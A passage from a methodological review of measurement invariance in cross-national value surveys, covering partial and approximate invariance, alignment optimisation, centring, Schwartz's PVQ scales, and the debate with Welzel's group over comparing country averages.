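Partial invariance requires only some of a construct's items, usually at least two, to have equal loadings and intercepts across countries. Researchers use these items, called anchor items, to put the countries on a common scale, and let the loadings and intercepts of the other items differ. In the example, they would let the intercept of the item about customs differ. The other two tradition items have the same averages in A and B, so the researchers would correctly conclude that the countries value tradition equally.

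*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses this approach to compare racial groups in the United States. The researchers set the average for white respondents to zero and use the anchor items to estimate how far other groups' averages lie above or below that. They argue that full scalar invariance is often unrealistic for scales whose items cover quite different topics.

Partial invariance is of little use for short scales. If a value has only two items, as nine of the ten values in the PVQ-21 do, both have to be anchors, so partial invariance is the same as full invariance. Some simulation studies also found that two invariant items are not enough, while a detailed one from 2019 found that partial invariance works under various conditions.

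Choosing the anchors is harder. Researchers usually free one item at a time, starting with whichever would improve the fit most. *What to do when scalar invariance fails* (Marsh et al., 2016) calls this stepwise procedure potentially questionable. In the example, people in B may value tradition as much as people in A and rate one item 0.9 lower for some unrelated reason. Or they may value tradition less, by enough to lower all three ratings by 0.9, while something about the other two items raises those ratings by 0.9. Both explanations produce the same averages. The stepwise procedure favours the first because it involves only one odd item, which is sensible but can be wrong.

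Partial invariance can give the right answer only for the averages that the model estimates. A plain average of the three tradition items still includes the non-invariant one and is 0.30 lower in B than in A.

### Approximate invariance

Approximate invariance lets every loading and intercept differ a little between countries. It uses Bayesian statistics, in which researchers start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they consider plausible before seeing the data. Here, the prior for the difference between two countries' loadings, or between their intercepts, is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance, often 0.01.

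A variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, so the researchers expect about 95 per cent of the differences in intercepts to be smaller than 0.2 scale points. In practice they often set this up through the variances and covariance of the two countries' parameters. If each loading has a variance of 0.5 and their covariance is 0.495, the variance of the difference is:

0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.495 = 0.01

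A smaller prior variance brings the test closer to exact invariance, and a larger one to the configural model, which lets loadings and intercepts differ freely across countries. To check the fit, researchers simulate data from the estimated model and count how often the simulated data fit the model worse than the real data do. If that almost never happens, the countries probably differ by more than the prior allows.

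The method suits comparisons of many countries with many small differences that cancel out. It works poorly when one item has a large difference, such as the 0.9 in the example, which is nine standard deviations from zero. The prior pulls that item's estimate toward the average and pushes the other items' estimates away from their true values.

Researchers have not settled how large the prior variance may be. Cieciuch and colleagues began with 0.01 when they tested the 57-item PVQ in eight countries, then raised it to 0.02 for three values that did not fit. They acknowledge that a larger variance makes it easier to establish invariance and ask whether even these small variances are too liberal. They cite simulations in which a variance of 0.05 did no harm, but a variance that large would allow typical differences of up to 0.44 points in an intercept, slightly more than the raw gap of 0.40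 between Germans and the full European sample on the wealth item.

Leitgöb and colleagues consider the simulations inconclusive. They suggest running the model with several variances and preferring the smallest at which the model still fits. They also cite evidence that the choice of variance can change country rankings, even among models that fit well.

### Alignment optimisation

The statisticians Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced alignment optimisation in 2014 to compare averages across many groups without requiring exact invariance. It is unrelated to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

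Alignment starts from the configural model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. This model fits equally well whatever average and variance one assumes for the construct in each country, because changing the loadings and intercepts can always offset a change in either. Alignment can therefore choose the averages and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across countries.

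"As similar as possible" here means minimising the sum of roughly the square roots of the differences, which favours a few large differences over many small ones. The table applies this to the intercepts in the example, with all figures in scale points.

| Assumed gap in tradition (B minus A) | Differences left in the three items | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
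| −0.3 | −0.6, +0.3, +0.3 | 1.87 | 0.54 |
| −0.9 | 0, +0.9, +0.9 | 1.90 | 1.62 |

The sum of square roots is smallest when the assumed gap is 0, the true gap in this example. Minimising the sum of squares instead would have spread the discrepancy over all three items and wrongly estimated B as less traditional by 0.3 points.

Rudnev (2019), in *Alignment method for measurement invariance*, recommends alignment when most loadings and intercepts are probably equal and a few are not, and approximate invariance when the data are noisy but probably invariant underneath. As a rule of thumb, alignment works if fewer than 20 per cent of the loadings and intercepts differ and the differences are spread across the countries, though it has worked in simulations where half of them differed. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, its success depends on whether the true pattern is also the simplest one that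 fits the data. If B really is less traditional and two of the three items are at fault, alignment will still estimate the gap as 0.

Alignment can handle very large datasets. Marsh and colleagues, who call scalar invariance an unachievable ideal, applied alignment to 44 items measuring eight constructs, answered by 249,840 people in 30 countries. They also extended the method so that researchers can use it to test hypotheses as well as to explore data. To judge whether an alignment has worked, researchers calculate how much of the variation between countries in loadings and intercepts comes from real differences in the construct's average and variance. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) aimed for a share above 0.90 and treated anything below 0.80 as poor, especially for intercepts. It also counted how many loadings and intercepts still differed.

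Both alignment and approximate invariance treat the pattern found in most countries as the standard. This is a weakness when respondents in different clusters of countries, such as regions or religious traditions, understand the items differently, because the largest cluster in the sample then sets the standard. In a mostly European sample, a non-European country would look like the exception even if its answers better reflected the construct. Newer methods, such as mixture multigroup factor analysis, instead sort countries into clusters within which the loadings or intercepts are equal.

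### Why centring cannot supply scalar invariance

Centring cannot correct an error in just one item, and one such error is enough to break scalar invariance.

To see how much of the error remains, suppose that countries A and B have the same average level of every value. Let dₚ be the gap between their average ratings of item p, and let D be the mean of these gaps over all the items in the inventory. Since the countries' values are the same, any gap comes from the intercepts. Centring lowers each country's average for every item by that country's overall mean, so the gap for item p becomes:

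dₚ − D

This is zero for every item only if all the gaps were equal to begin with. If two items p and q have different gaps, centring leaves the difference between them as it was:

(dₚ − D) − (d_q − D) = dₚ − d_q

In the earlier example, people in B rate one of the three tradition items 0.9 lower than people in A, so their raw score for tradition is 0.9 / 3 = 0.30 lower. On a 57-item inventory, their overall mean is 0.9 / 57, or about 0.016, lower. Centring therefore changes the gap in tradition from −0.30 to about −0.284 and raises B's score for every other value by 0.016. This removes one nineteenth of the error in tradition and adds a small error to each of the other eighteen values. On the PVQ-21, which has two tradition items, the same problem would lower tradition by 0.45, and centring would remove only 0.043 of that.

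Dividing by each person's standard deviation would not help, because it rescales all of that person's scores by the same factor. Only information about the particular item, such as interviews about how respondents understood it, can show that the item is at fault.

Centring can help when the problem is common to all items. Cheung and Chan (2003), in *Reducing Uniform Response Bias with Ipsative Measurement in Multiple-Group Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, propose a method for testing the invariance of centred scores in this case, and demonstrate it on a Chinese personality inventory. A special method is needed because centred ratings always add up to zero, so their covariance matrix is singular and lacks the inverse that ordinary factor analysis requires. Fischer and Milfont warn that even a method designed for such scores gives fit statistics that differ considerably from those for the raw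 ratings. A researcher who centres the ratings and then runs the usual invariance tests may therefore get misleading results.

### The 16-country comparison

He, Van De Vijver and colleagues (2017), in *On enhancing the cross-cultural comparability of Likert-Scale Personality and Value Measures*, tested how well the corrections work in practice. They gave personality and value questionnaires to university students in 16 countries and compared several ways of making the answers comparable:

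| Procedure | Effect on comparability |
|---|---|
| Anchoring vignettes | Slight improvement |
| Correcting for measured response styles | No effect |
| Centring | Lower comparability |
| Parcelling (combining items before the analysis) | Slight improvement |
| Treating answers as ordered categories, not as numbers | Higher levels of comparability |

No procedure produced scalar invariance. The vignettes failed the invariance tests, so students in different countries probably did not judge the fictional people in the same way. Parcelling may also have improved the test results more than the scores, because averaging an odd item with two sound ones makes the odd item harder to detect but does not remove its effect.

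Centring also reduced internal consistency, the degree to which items for the same construct correlate. This objection is less serious than it sounds, because people who rate everything highly inflate the correlations between all items, and a correction that removes this habit should reduce internal consistency. The drop in comparability is a more serious objection, although the difficulty of factor-analysing centred scores may have contributed to it.

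Correcting for response styles was the only procedure that seemed to make countries' average conscientiousness scores agree better with outside evidence. A correction can thus make some country averages more accurate without making the scale invariant.

*A conversation with Jamis He* (European Journal of Personality, 2017) explains that a Chinese respondent's 4 ("agree") may correspond more closely to a Mexican respondent's 5 ("strongly agree") than to the Mexican's 4. The interview also describes international school tests in which, within each country, students who report more motivation to learn tend to do better. Between countries the correlation is negative, because students in China, Korea and Japan score high on achievement but tend to report low motivation. Jamis He attributes this mainly to a lack of comparability, though correlations between country averages can differ from those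 between individuals for other reasons. The interview advises researchers never to assume that average scores from different cultures are comparable, and to put more effort into collecting data than into correcting it afterwards.

Some researchers have since stopped centring. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* used raw scores, partly because He and colleagues had found that centring reduces invariance. Others analyse both raw and centred scores. *On being better than average in values*, which examines whether people think their own values are better than other people's, reports highly consistent results from the two. Such agreement suggests that the result is not due to a general habit of giving high or low ratings. It is not evidence that the individual items are invariant, because a non-invariant item affects raw and centred scores almost equally.

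## Where invariance fails for value scales

Value scales usually reach metric invariance, so researchers can compare how values relate to age or voting across countries. When a study covers more than a few countries, the scales seldom reach scalar invariance, which researchers need to compare average scores. How badly a scale fails depends on the questionnaire, the countries and the value being measured.

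### The 21 European items

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested the PVQ-21 on the first round of the European Social Survey, with 39,596 respondents in 19 European countries and Israel. They first ran a separate factor analysis in each country. In every country, at least two pairs of values correlated too strongly to be treated as separate constructs. Depending on the country, only five to eight distinct values remained.

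For the joint analysis, the study merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven values. It also had to let four items count toward a second value. The study accepted this model at the configural and metric levels, where the CFI was 0.91. At the scalar level, the CFI fell to 0.82, a drop nine times the conventional limit of 0.01. The study concluded that researchers should not compare average values across all 20 countries.

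Invariance was easier to establish for pairs of countries. For Denmark and Spain, the researchers reached partial scalar invariance for all seven values after freeing the intercepts of five items. They estimated that Spaniards value security 0.91 scale points more than Danes do, and that Danes value hedonism 0.40 points more than Spaniards do. Danes and Belgians were also comparable on all seven values, but Belgians and Spaniards were comparable on only five. Two countries that are each comparable with a third are therefore not always comparable with each other on every value, which makes it difficult to place many countries on one chart.

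Merging values is consistent with Schwartz's circle, since 59 of the 61 pairs that the researchers merged in the separate analyses were neighbours on it. Multidimensional scaling, another method, plots items on a plane with strongly correlated items close together. In 15 of the 20 countries, each of the ten values had its own region on this plane. Factor analysis separates neighbouring values less easily because it groups items by what they have in common, and neighbouring values have a lot in common. Still, researchers who score conformity and tradition separately on the PVQ-21 are treating them as two constructs when people's answers to the two sets of items barely differ.

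### Forty items against 21

A longer questionnaire helps somewhat. In *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, Cieciuch and Davidov (2012) gave the PVQ-40 to 602 people in Poland and 602 in Germany, mostly students. They analysed the full set of answers, then only the 21 items closest to the European version.

With the full questionnaire, exact scalar invariance failed for all four broad groups of values. The CFI fell by 0.013 for self-transcendence, 0.016 for self-enhancement, 0.064 for openness to change and 0.154 for conservation. In the conservation group, the items that failed most clearly were about behaving properly, being polite, national security and avoiding illness. Poles and Germans who valued conservation equally would have rated these items differently.

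The researchers reached partial scalar invariance for most values by dropping six items and freeing the intercepts of eight others. Stimulation still failed because only one of its three items was left as an anchor. They counted nine of the ten values as comparable, but conformity and tradition had to share a score, so there were only eight comparable scores.

In the 21-item version, only seven of the ten values passed the invariance test. Benevolence, hedonism and stimulation failed because each has two items, one of which worked differently in the two countries. These items were about loyalty, enjoying life's pleasures and taking risks, respectively.

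More items give researchers more possible anchors, but the faulty items still affect the plain averages that most users of the questionnaire calculate.

### Nineteen values in eight countries

Cieciuch and colleagues report two tests of the first 57-item questionnaire on the same 3,011 people in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Both left out nine items that had worked poorly in earlier research. These are the results of the exact test:

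| Full or partial scalar invariance | Values |
|---|---|
| In all eight countries | Self-direction (thought), self-direction (action), stimulation, security (societal), benevolence (caring) |
| In six or seven countries | Hedonism, power (dominance), power (resources), security (personal), universalism (nature), universalism (concern), universalism (tolerance) |
| In none | Achievement, face, tradition, conformity (rules), conformity (interpersonal), humility, benevolence (dependability) |

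The researchers summarise this as scalar invariance for ten of the nineteen values, although their detailed results do not show a clear split between ten values and the other nine. One entry also looks wrong, because it lists self-direction of action as having full scalar invariance everywhere but no metric invariance in Italy. This is impossible because scalar invariance includes the equal loadings that define metric invariance.

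All nineteen values passed the approximate test, though stimulation, achievement and humility did so only with the larger prior variance of 0.02. This is odd for stimulation, which had passed the exact test in all eight countries. The two tests measure fit differently, so the approximate test is not simply a more lenient version of the exact one.

A value can also pass the approximate test despite problems with single items. For the item about maintaining traditional values or beliefs, seven of the sixteen loadings and intercepts differed significantly from what the prior allowed, yet tradition as a whole passed. The study used convenience samples of people who were easy to recruit, so the result may not hold for whole populations.

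Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, applied the approximate test to a much larger set of PVQ-21 answers, from 274,447 people in the 15 countries that took part in all of the first six rounds of the European Social Survey. Openness to change and self-enhancement passed in almost every round. Self-transcendence and conservation passed for only some of the countries. So even with this looser test and such similar countries, researchers could not compare all 15 on conservation, the broad group that contains tradition, conformity and security.

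### Forty-nine cultural groups

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) is the widest test of a Schwartz questionnaire. It covers 53,472 people and 32 language versions of the PVQ-RR, the final form of the 57-item questionnaire. Local researchers collected the data between 2017 and 2020 on every inhabited continent, mostly from convenience samples.

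The researchers first checked reliability with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items for a value correlate, which is 1 at most. They set a threshold of 0.60. Fifteen of the nineteen values exceeded it in at least 41 of the 49 groups. The other four did so less often:

| Value | Groups with alpha above 0.60 | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction (thought) | 35 | 0.65 |
| Achievement | 27 | 0.60 |
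| Security (personal) | 16 | 0.58 |
| Humility | 4 | 0.47 |

Low reliability matters less for national averages than for individual scores, because random errors largely cancel out over many people. But a low alpha can also mean that the items measure different things, and averaging does not correct that. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect this is the case for humility, which lies between conservation and self-transcendence on the value circle and may be too mixed for a few similar items to capture.

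They then tested invariance separately for the four broad groups of values. The table gives the CFI at each level:

| Values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

Self-transcendence, conservation and, narrowly, openness to change reached metric invariance. Self-enhancement did not reach even configural invariance, judged by a measure of fit other than the CFI. It came close to metric invariance after the researchers allowed for extra similarity between two pairs of items, such as having ambitions and being successful. None of the four value groups reached scalar invariance, and the drops in the CFI were about seven to twelve times the usual limit.

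The self-enhancement model fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arabs in Israel. Across the 49 groups, its fit correlated at 0.55 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where life is harder, people distinguish less between wealth, power and success. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the samples also differed in other ways, such as average age, which was 19 in Costa Rica and 46 in South Africa.

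Because scalar invariance failed, Schwartz and Cieciuch declined to publish norms, which they thought would mislead. They reported only the spread of the 49 groups' averages for each value, to show which values people generally rank high or low. The 2024 study of mental health chatbots compared its four models with these same data. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not test for partial or approximate invariance, and they expect some values to be comparable within smaller sets of countries.

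### Emancipative values in the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey's index of emancipative values has had more serious problems. Welzel built the index from twelve questions to measure how much people value free choice and equal opportunities. The questions form four components: autonomy, equality, choice and voice.

Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested the index on more than 300,000 respondents in 99 countries, surveyed between 1995 and 2014. Even with all countries pooled, many questions were only weakly related to their components, with loadings below 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. These included all but one of the questions on voice. Sokolov then compared ten cultural zones, such as groups of countries with a shared religious history, and found that the index failed even configural invariance, meaning that the twelve questions do not sort into the same four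 components everywhere. A higher score may therefore mean different things in different zones.

Using multigroup factor analysis, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods similarly found in 2016 that value orientations from the World Values Survey were not comparable across most of the countries.

The questions on choice, which ask whether people find abortion, divorce and homosexuality acceptable, did much better in Sokolov's analysis and passed the approximate test across countries. They may work better because each names a specific practice, which leaves less room for interpretation than a question about giving people more say.

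The index shares questions on abortion, homosexuality, children's obedience and national goals with the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, although the two are different measures. The map's method does not test for invariance. It pools all respondents and gives each question the same weight everywhere, so it produces a position for every country whether or not people in different countries understand the questions in the same way.

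### Where the circle itself weakens

In some countries, the relations between the values also depart from Schwartz's circle. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) pooled 318 studies in a meta-analysis and sorted the countries into eight clusters. Strack and Dobewall (2012) report in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* that two of the clusters, one of them consisting of eastern European samples from the European Social Survey, did not fit the circle. In these two clusters, the values lay along a line, with universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition and security at one end and the other five values at the other.

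The circle of values needs two axes. One runs from personal values, such as power and stimulation, to social values, such as benevolence and tradition. The other runs from protection (self-enhancement and conservation) to growth (openness to change and self-transcendence). If people's answers hardly vary along one axis, the circle flattens into an ellipse and eventually a line. Strack and Dobewall measured this in 98 national samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey. The growth–protection axis accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in answers in Austria in 2002 but only 2 per cent in Turkey in 2008. It accounted for less than 5 per cent in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine.

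The strength of this axis correlated at 0.76 with an index of economic and social development. An earlier study co-authored by Schwartz found a similar pattern and concluded that the circle fits "somewhat less well" in less developed societies. Strack and Dobewall think this understates the problem, and their figures support them, since an axis that explains 2 per cent of the variation has almost disappeared.

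Response style may be part of the reason. A general tendency to give high or low ratings accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in Belgium in 2006 and 32 per cent in Turkey in 2008, and the growth–protection axis was weak where this tendency was strong. But the personal–social axis was no weaker in those samples, so response style has not hidden all differences between values.

The newer PVQ-RR reproduces the circle better. Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled the 49 groups and found all nineteen values in the predicted order. The second dimension largely contrasts growth with protection. The values' positions along it closely matched the overall pattern in 40 of the groups, but clearly did not in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines. The match was again closer in more developed societies, with a correlation of 0.48.

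The format of the questions matters too. According to Schwartz and Cieciuch, the abstract items of the older Schwartz Value Survey worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling, so Schwartz developed portrait items. People compare themselves with others all the time, so they can answer these items without having thought about their values. A questionnaire that depends on schooling is bound to work differently in countries with different levels of education, even if it works well among university students in all of them.

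### Validation within one country

Researchers often report that a questionnaire is valid in a particular country. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60 for *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*. They found that the four broad groups of values were reliable and that the values roughly formed the expected circle. Humility was again the least reliable value, with an alpha of 0.47.

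They also tested invariance between groups of Chinese respondents. Scalar invariance held for men and women, with the CFI falling by no more than 0.002. It failed across age groups, where the CFI fell by 0.024 to 0.032, so a teenager and a 50-year-old with the same values may answer differently. If age affects how Chinese people answer, some apparent differences between countries may come from comparing samples of students with samples of older adults.

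Wang and colleagues conclude that their results confirm the theory's cross-cultural consistency. Their data show that the questionnaire works reasonably well in China, but they cannot show that a 5 from a Chinese respondent means the same as a 5 from a Polish one, because testing that requires answers from both countries. The same caution applies to their finding that Chinese people rank societal security highest while people elsewhere rank benevolence highest. If Chinese respondents rate the security items higher for reasons unrelated to the value, correcting for this could change the order.

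The researchers also attribute some features of the Chinese circle to Chinese culture. For example, they link the closeness of societal security to universalism with collectivism. But Schwartz and Cieciuch found societal security closer than expected to universalism across all 49 groups, and they attribute this to a shared concern for the wider society. In a study of one country, it is hard to tell a national peculiarity from a general property of the questionnaire.

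### Why the scales fail

Translation is the most obvious cause. The translators of the PVQ-RR had their work translated back into English, and Schwartz checked each version. This catches gross errors but cannot guarantee that two phrases sound equally strong. Even simple sentences can be hard to translate, as the 2025 revision of the European scale shows. Sommer and colleagues explain that the survey was moving from interviews to online and paper questionnaires, so it needed short items in a single gender-neutral version. English has the neutral "they", but most of the survey's other languages have no equivalent. In French, "this person" is "la personne", so the pronoun that follows is feminine for every respondent.

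People can also read a correctly translated item in different ways. Before the new scale went into use, researchers asked 21 people in Germany, in Arabic, German or Russian, how they understood it. Most had no difficulty, but Ukrainian refugees asked whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they were now, and some participants were unsure which state was meant in the item about a strong state that defends its citizens. A statistical test would have shown only that an item's intercept differed between groups, without identifying these causes. The survey team added "now" to the introduction and told translators that the item about the state refers to the country where the respondent lives.

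Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026), in *Context Matters*, looked for causes of this kind in the 2017 European Values Study, using questions about how concerned people are for the living conditions of Europeans, immigrants and humanity as a whole. "Immigrants" may bring to mind refugees in one country and foreign workers in another, while "Europeans" may mean citizens of the European Union or only a country's neighbours. Differences between countries in how the items worked were associated with levels of immigration, attachment to Europe and broader cultural values. The researchers consider translation and sampling unlikely causes because the survey's standards are strict, but a comparison of some 20 countries cannot establish the causes conclusively.

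The way the survey is conducted can also differ between countries. In the first European round, 86 per cent of respondents answered the values questions with an interviewer present, but in Finland and Sweden almost everyone returned them by post. If people are more careful to give respectable answers in front of an interviewer, Finns and Swedes will appear to have slightly different values for that reason alone.

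The design of the questionnaires also causes invariance to fail, in two ways. There are too few items, which kept benevolence from reaching partial invariance in Poland and Germany. Any division of the circle also puts some closely related items on opposite sides of a boundary. The short European scale makes both problems worse. Its average alpha for the ten basic values is 0.57, compared with 0.64 for the PVQ-40 and 0.76 for the PVQ-RR.

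The revised European scale still has too few items for some values. Tradition, stimulation and hedonism have only one item each, even when researchers score the scale for ten values. Sommer and colleagues expect the relative importance of values to stay much the same as under the old scale, but acknowledge that only the new data can confirm this.

### The values that fail most often

Tradition and conformity have the worst record. They merge in both the PVQ-21 and the PVQ-40, and neither tradition nor the two kinds of conformity reached exact scalar invariance in the eight-country study. Part of the problem with tradition was that one of its two PVQ-21 items is about being humble and modest, which a person can value without caring about customs. That item's intercept was also among those that had to differ between Denmark and Spain. The nineteen-value version made humility a separate value,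 but humility was then the least reliable of the nineteen, and tradition still failed the exact invariance test.

Achievement also fails often. It merges with power in the PVQ-21, is unreliable in nearly half of the 49 groups, and failed the exact test in all eight countries. Stimulation failed between Poland and Germany but passed the exact test in the eight countries. Self-direction has done better than most scales, although its "thought" half has low reliability in some groups.

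These failures affect comparisons between religious and secular societies, or between richer and poorer ones. Such societies are expected to differ most on values such as tradition and conformity, where a gap in average scores is harder to trust than a gap in self-direction.

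## Whether countries can be compared when invariance fails

Most methodologists conclude from such failures that researchers should not compare the countries' average scores. Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart disputed this in a 2021 article that drew two critical replies. They argue that invariance often fails for arithmetical reasons, even when people everywhere understand the questions the same way. They also think the best test of a value index is whether it predicts outside facts, such as how democratic a country is. Both arguments reflect a disagreement about what an index measures.

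### Reflective and formative measurement

Invariance tests assume reflective measurement, in which the construct causes the answers. If it does, the items for a construct should correlate, and one good item can replace another.

In formative measurement, the answers make up the index. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption. Researchers can add up the units people drink as beer, wine and spirits, and the total is meaningful even if beer drinkers never drink wine. No construct produces these answers, so there are no loadings or intercepts to compare, and failing an invariance test is not a reason to reject the total.

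Welzel defends the index of emancipative values on similar grounds, calling the principle "compositional substitutability" in a reply to a critic (Welzel, 2016, *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*). Two countries can get the same total score through different mixes of answers, one perhaps through tolerance of divorce and the other through wanting children to be independent. If the same totals lead to the same outcomes, Welzel treats the mixes as interchangeable.

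In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) asks how valuing independence can make up for a lack of tolerance. A score of 0.5 could mean one without the other, or a moderate amount of both. Rudnev also calls the formative approach authoritarian. If the items do not correlate with one another in Uganda, its defenders can say that Ugandans have not yet developed the value, so no data could count against the concept. Welzel replies that by this logic medicine could not define health.

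Researchers can define an index however they like, but that does not make its components comparable across countries. An alcohol total that counts glasses of wine is wrong if a glass is twice as large in one country, and a formative value index is similarly wrong if a translator has worded one question more strongly.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical reason to treat values as formative. Welzel's earlier work gives this objection some support. According to *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Welzel's 2013 book reported a factor analysis of the twelve questions, with almost all loadings above 0.7. Factor analysis assumes that the answers have a common cause, although Welzel did not base the argument for the index on that analysis.

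The formative defence suits the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map better than it suits Schwartz's inventories. The map combines questions on topics as different as happiness and signing petitions, whereas the items for one of Schwartz's values are meant to describe a single goal in different ways. Defining tradition as the sum of the three tradition items therefore means giving up Schwartz's theory.

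### How a closed scale can break invariance

In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert argue that invariance fails as an arithmetical result of large differences between group averages on scales with fixed end points.

Suppose three people in each of two countries rate two items on a scale from 1 to 6. All six people rate the demanding item at their own level of the value and the easy item one point higher, up to the maximum of 6.

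| | Level of the value | Demanding item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Country B | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 6 |

In A, the rating of the easy item rises by one point for each level of the value, so its loading is 1. In B, the last person would have given a 7, but the scale stops at 6. The best straight line through B's ratings rises by only half a point per level, so the loading is 0.5 and metric invariance fails. Yet the two countries meet the formal definition of invariance, because a person at level 4 gives the same two answers in both. The standard test goes wrong because it fits a straight line to ratings that level off.

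The effect is strongest where nearly everyone agrees. On any closed scale, the variance of the ratings cannot exceed:

(mean − lowest option) × (highest option − mean)

On the World Values Survey's ten-point question about homosexuality, the standard deviation can be as high as 4.5 in a country with a mean of 5.5, but no higher than 2.1 in a country with a mean of 1.5. When answers hardly vary, factor loadings are weak. In *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* (2024), Zhirkov and Welzel found that differences between countries' factor solutions for questions on sexual emancipation reflected little more than differences in how much answers varied.

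Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025) found a similar pattern in 30 countries' answers to an eight-item scale about whether society is fair and works as it should. They sorted the countries by how widely answers varied, and only a group with wide variation, which included the United States and Denmark, reached acceptable scalar invariance. Countries such as Serbia and Lebanon, where most people agreed that the system was unfair, fitted poorly.

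Meuleman and colleagues object that factor analysis does not have to be linear. Versions for ordered categories assume that a person moves up to the next rating when an unobserved response crosses a threshold. The top rating then covers every response above the last threshold, including that of the person in B who would have given a 7.

Sokolov used a method of this kind in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, and the index still failed configural invariance. In each of the ten cultural zones, at least one question had a loading that was below 0.3, statistically insignificant or negative. The end of a scale can push a loading toward zero but cannot by itself make it negative, so this effect probably explains only some of the index's failures.

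This explanation probably accounts for less in Schwartz's inventories. The 21 European items average about 4.3 out of 6, well short of the maximum, and societies differ less on these values than on religion or homosexuality. The items on politeness and avoiding illness failed invariance between Poles and Germans, even though the two groups are not at opposite ends of the scale on either.

An arithmetical failure can also distort averages. In the example, B's true average is 2 points above A's. The demanding item shows this gap correctly, but the easy item shows a gap of only 1.67 points.

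### Validation by outside variables

Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, propose judging validity mainly by "external linkage". They argue that a set of items can show no coherence among individuals and still produce country averages that are strongly linked to other national characteristics. Welzel attributes this to random error, which blurs individual answers but cancels out in averages.

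This is true of random error. If each person's answer is typically off by 1.2 points in a random direction, the average of 1,500 people is off by only about 0.03. But if a translation lowers everyone's rating by 0.9 points, the average is also 0.9 too low, however large the sample.

Meuleman and colleagues argue that validating country scores against outside variables is circular, because correlating the scores with anything already assumes that they are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree with Welzel's group that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. But they use simulations, World Values Survey data and earlier research on intelligence and response styles to show that biased scores can still produce the correlations a theory predicts.

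A small calculation shows how. Suppose a value and national wealth each have a standard deviation of 1 across countries, and their true correlation is 0.3. Suppose also that people in richer countries rate the items higher for some unrelated reason, by 0.5 for each standard deviation of wealth. The observed correlation is then:

(0.3 + 0.5) / √(1 + 0.25 + 0.3) = 0.64

The biased index looks more valid than an unbiased one would. If the bias is in the opposite direction, the correlation becomes −0.21, and a researcher might discard a sound theory.

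Kusano and colleagues used outside measures to decide between raw and corrected scores. Raw country scores on their fairness scale correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good government. Correcting the scores with alignment optimisation reduced their standard deviation across countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and weakened their correlations with two of the three outside measures. Kusano and colleagues concluded that the correction had removed real differences between societies.

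*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on their article, questions whether such correlations can separate real differences from bias. In simulations designed to resemble Kusano's data, unequal intercepts made correlations between countries weaker and less stable. Bias in the same direction as the construct inflated the correlations, and bias in the opposite direction suppressed them. Kusano and colleagues had adjusted for each sample's average age and share of women, but the commentary notes that adjusting a total score does not correct a faulty item within it.

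The raw scores correlate with measures of good government, which is some evidence that the fairness scale measures something real, but weaker evidence about any one country. Indians rated their system highly although India does poorly on all three outside measures, and we cannot tell from the correlations alone whether Indians really think their system is fair or use the scale differently.

Kusano and colleagues also describe a dispute over Libya, where an overwhelming majority reject homosexuality and the law forbids it. Fischer and colleagues consider the question biased there because people may be unwilling to endorse something illegal. Welzel's side considers the law part of the culture that the question is supposed to measure. Who is right depends on whether a researcher wants to know what Libyans privately think or what they can say in public. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* proposes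 drawing causal diagrams of such possibilities, so that researchers try to explain a failed test instead of taking it as a ban on further analysis.

### Averaging over items that disagree

Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) go further than most critics and deny that valid comparisons require invariance. If intercepts differ, the gap between two countries varies from item to item. In their view, researchers can still report the average gap, just as a medical trial can report a drug's average effect even though the drug works better for some patients.

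In the earlier example, the gaps between countries A and B on the three tradition items were −0.9, 0 and 0. The plain average is −0.30, while partial invariance and alignment treat the first item as faulty and give 0. Robitzsch and Lüdtke see no statistical reason to prefer either answer, because the choice depends on an assumption about how the differences between items arose, and a few items are not enough to test it. They would drop an item only with substantive evidence against it, such as a translation error.

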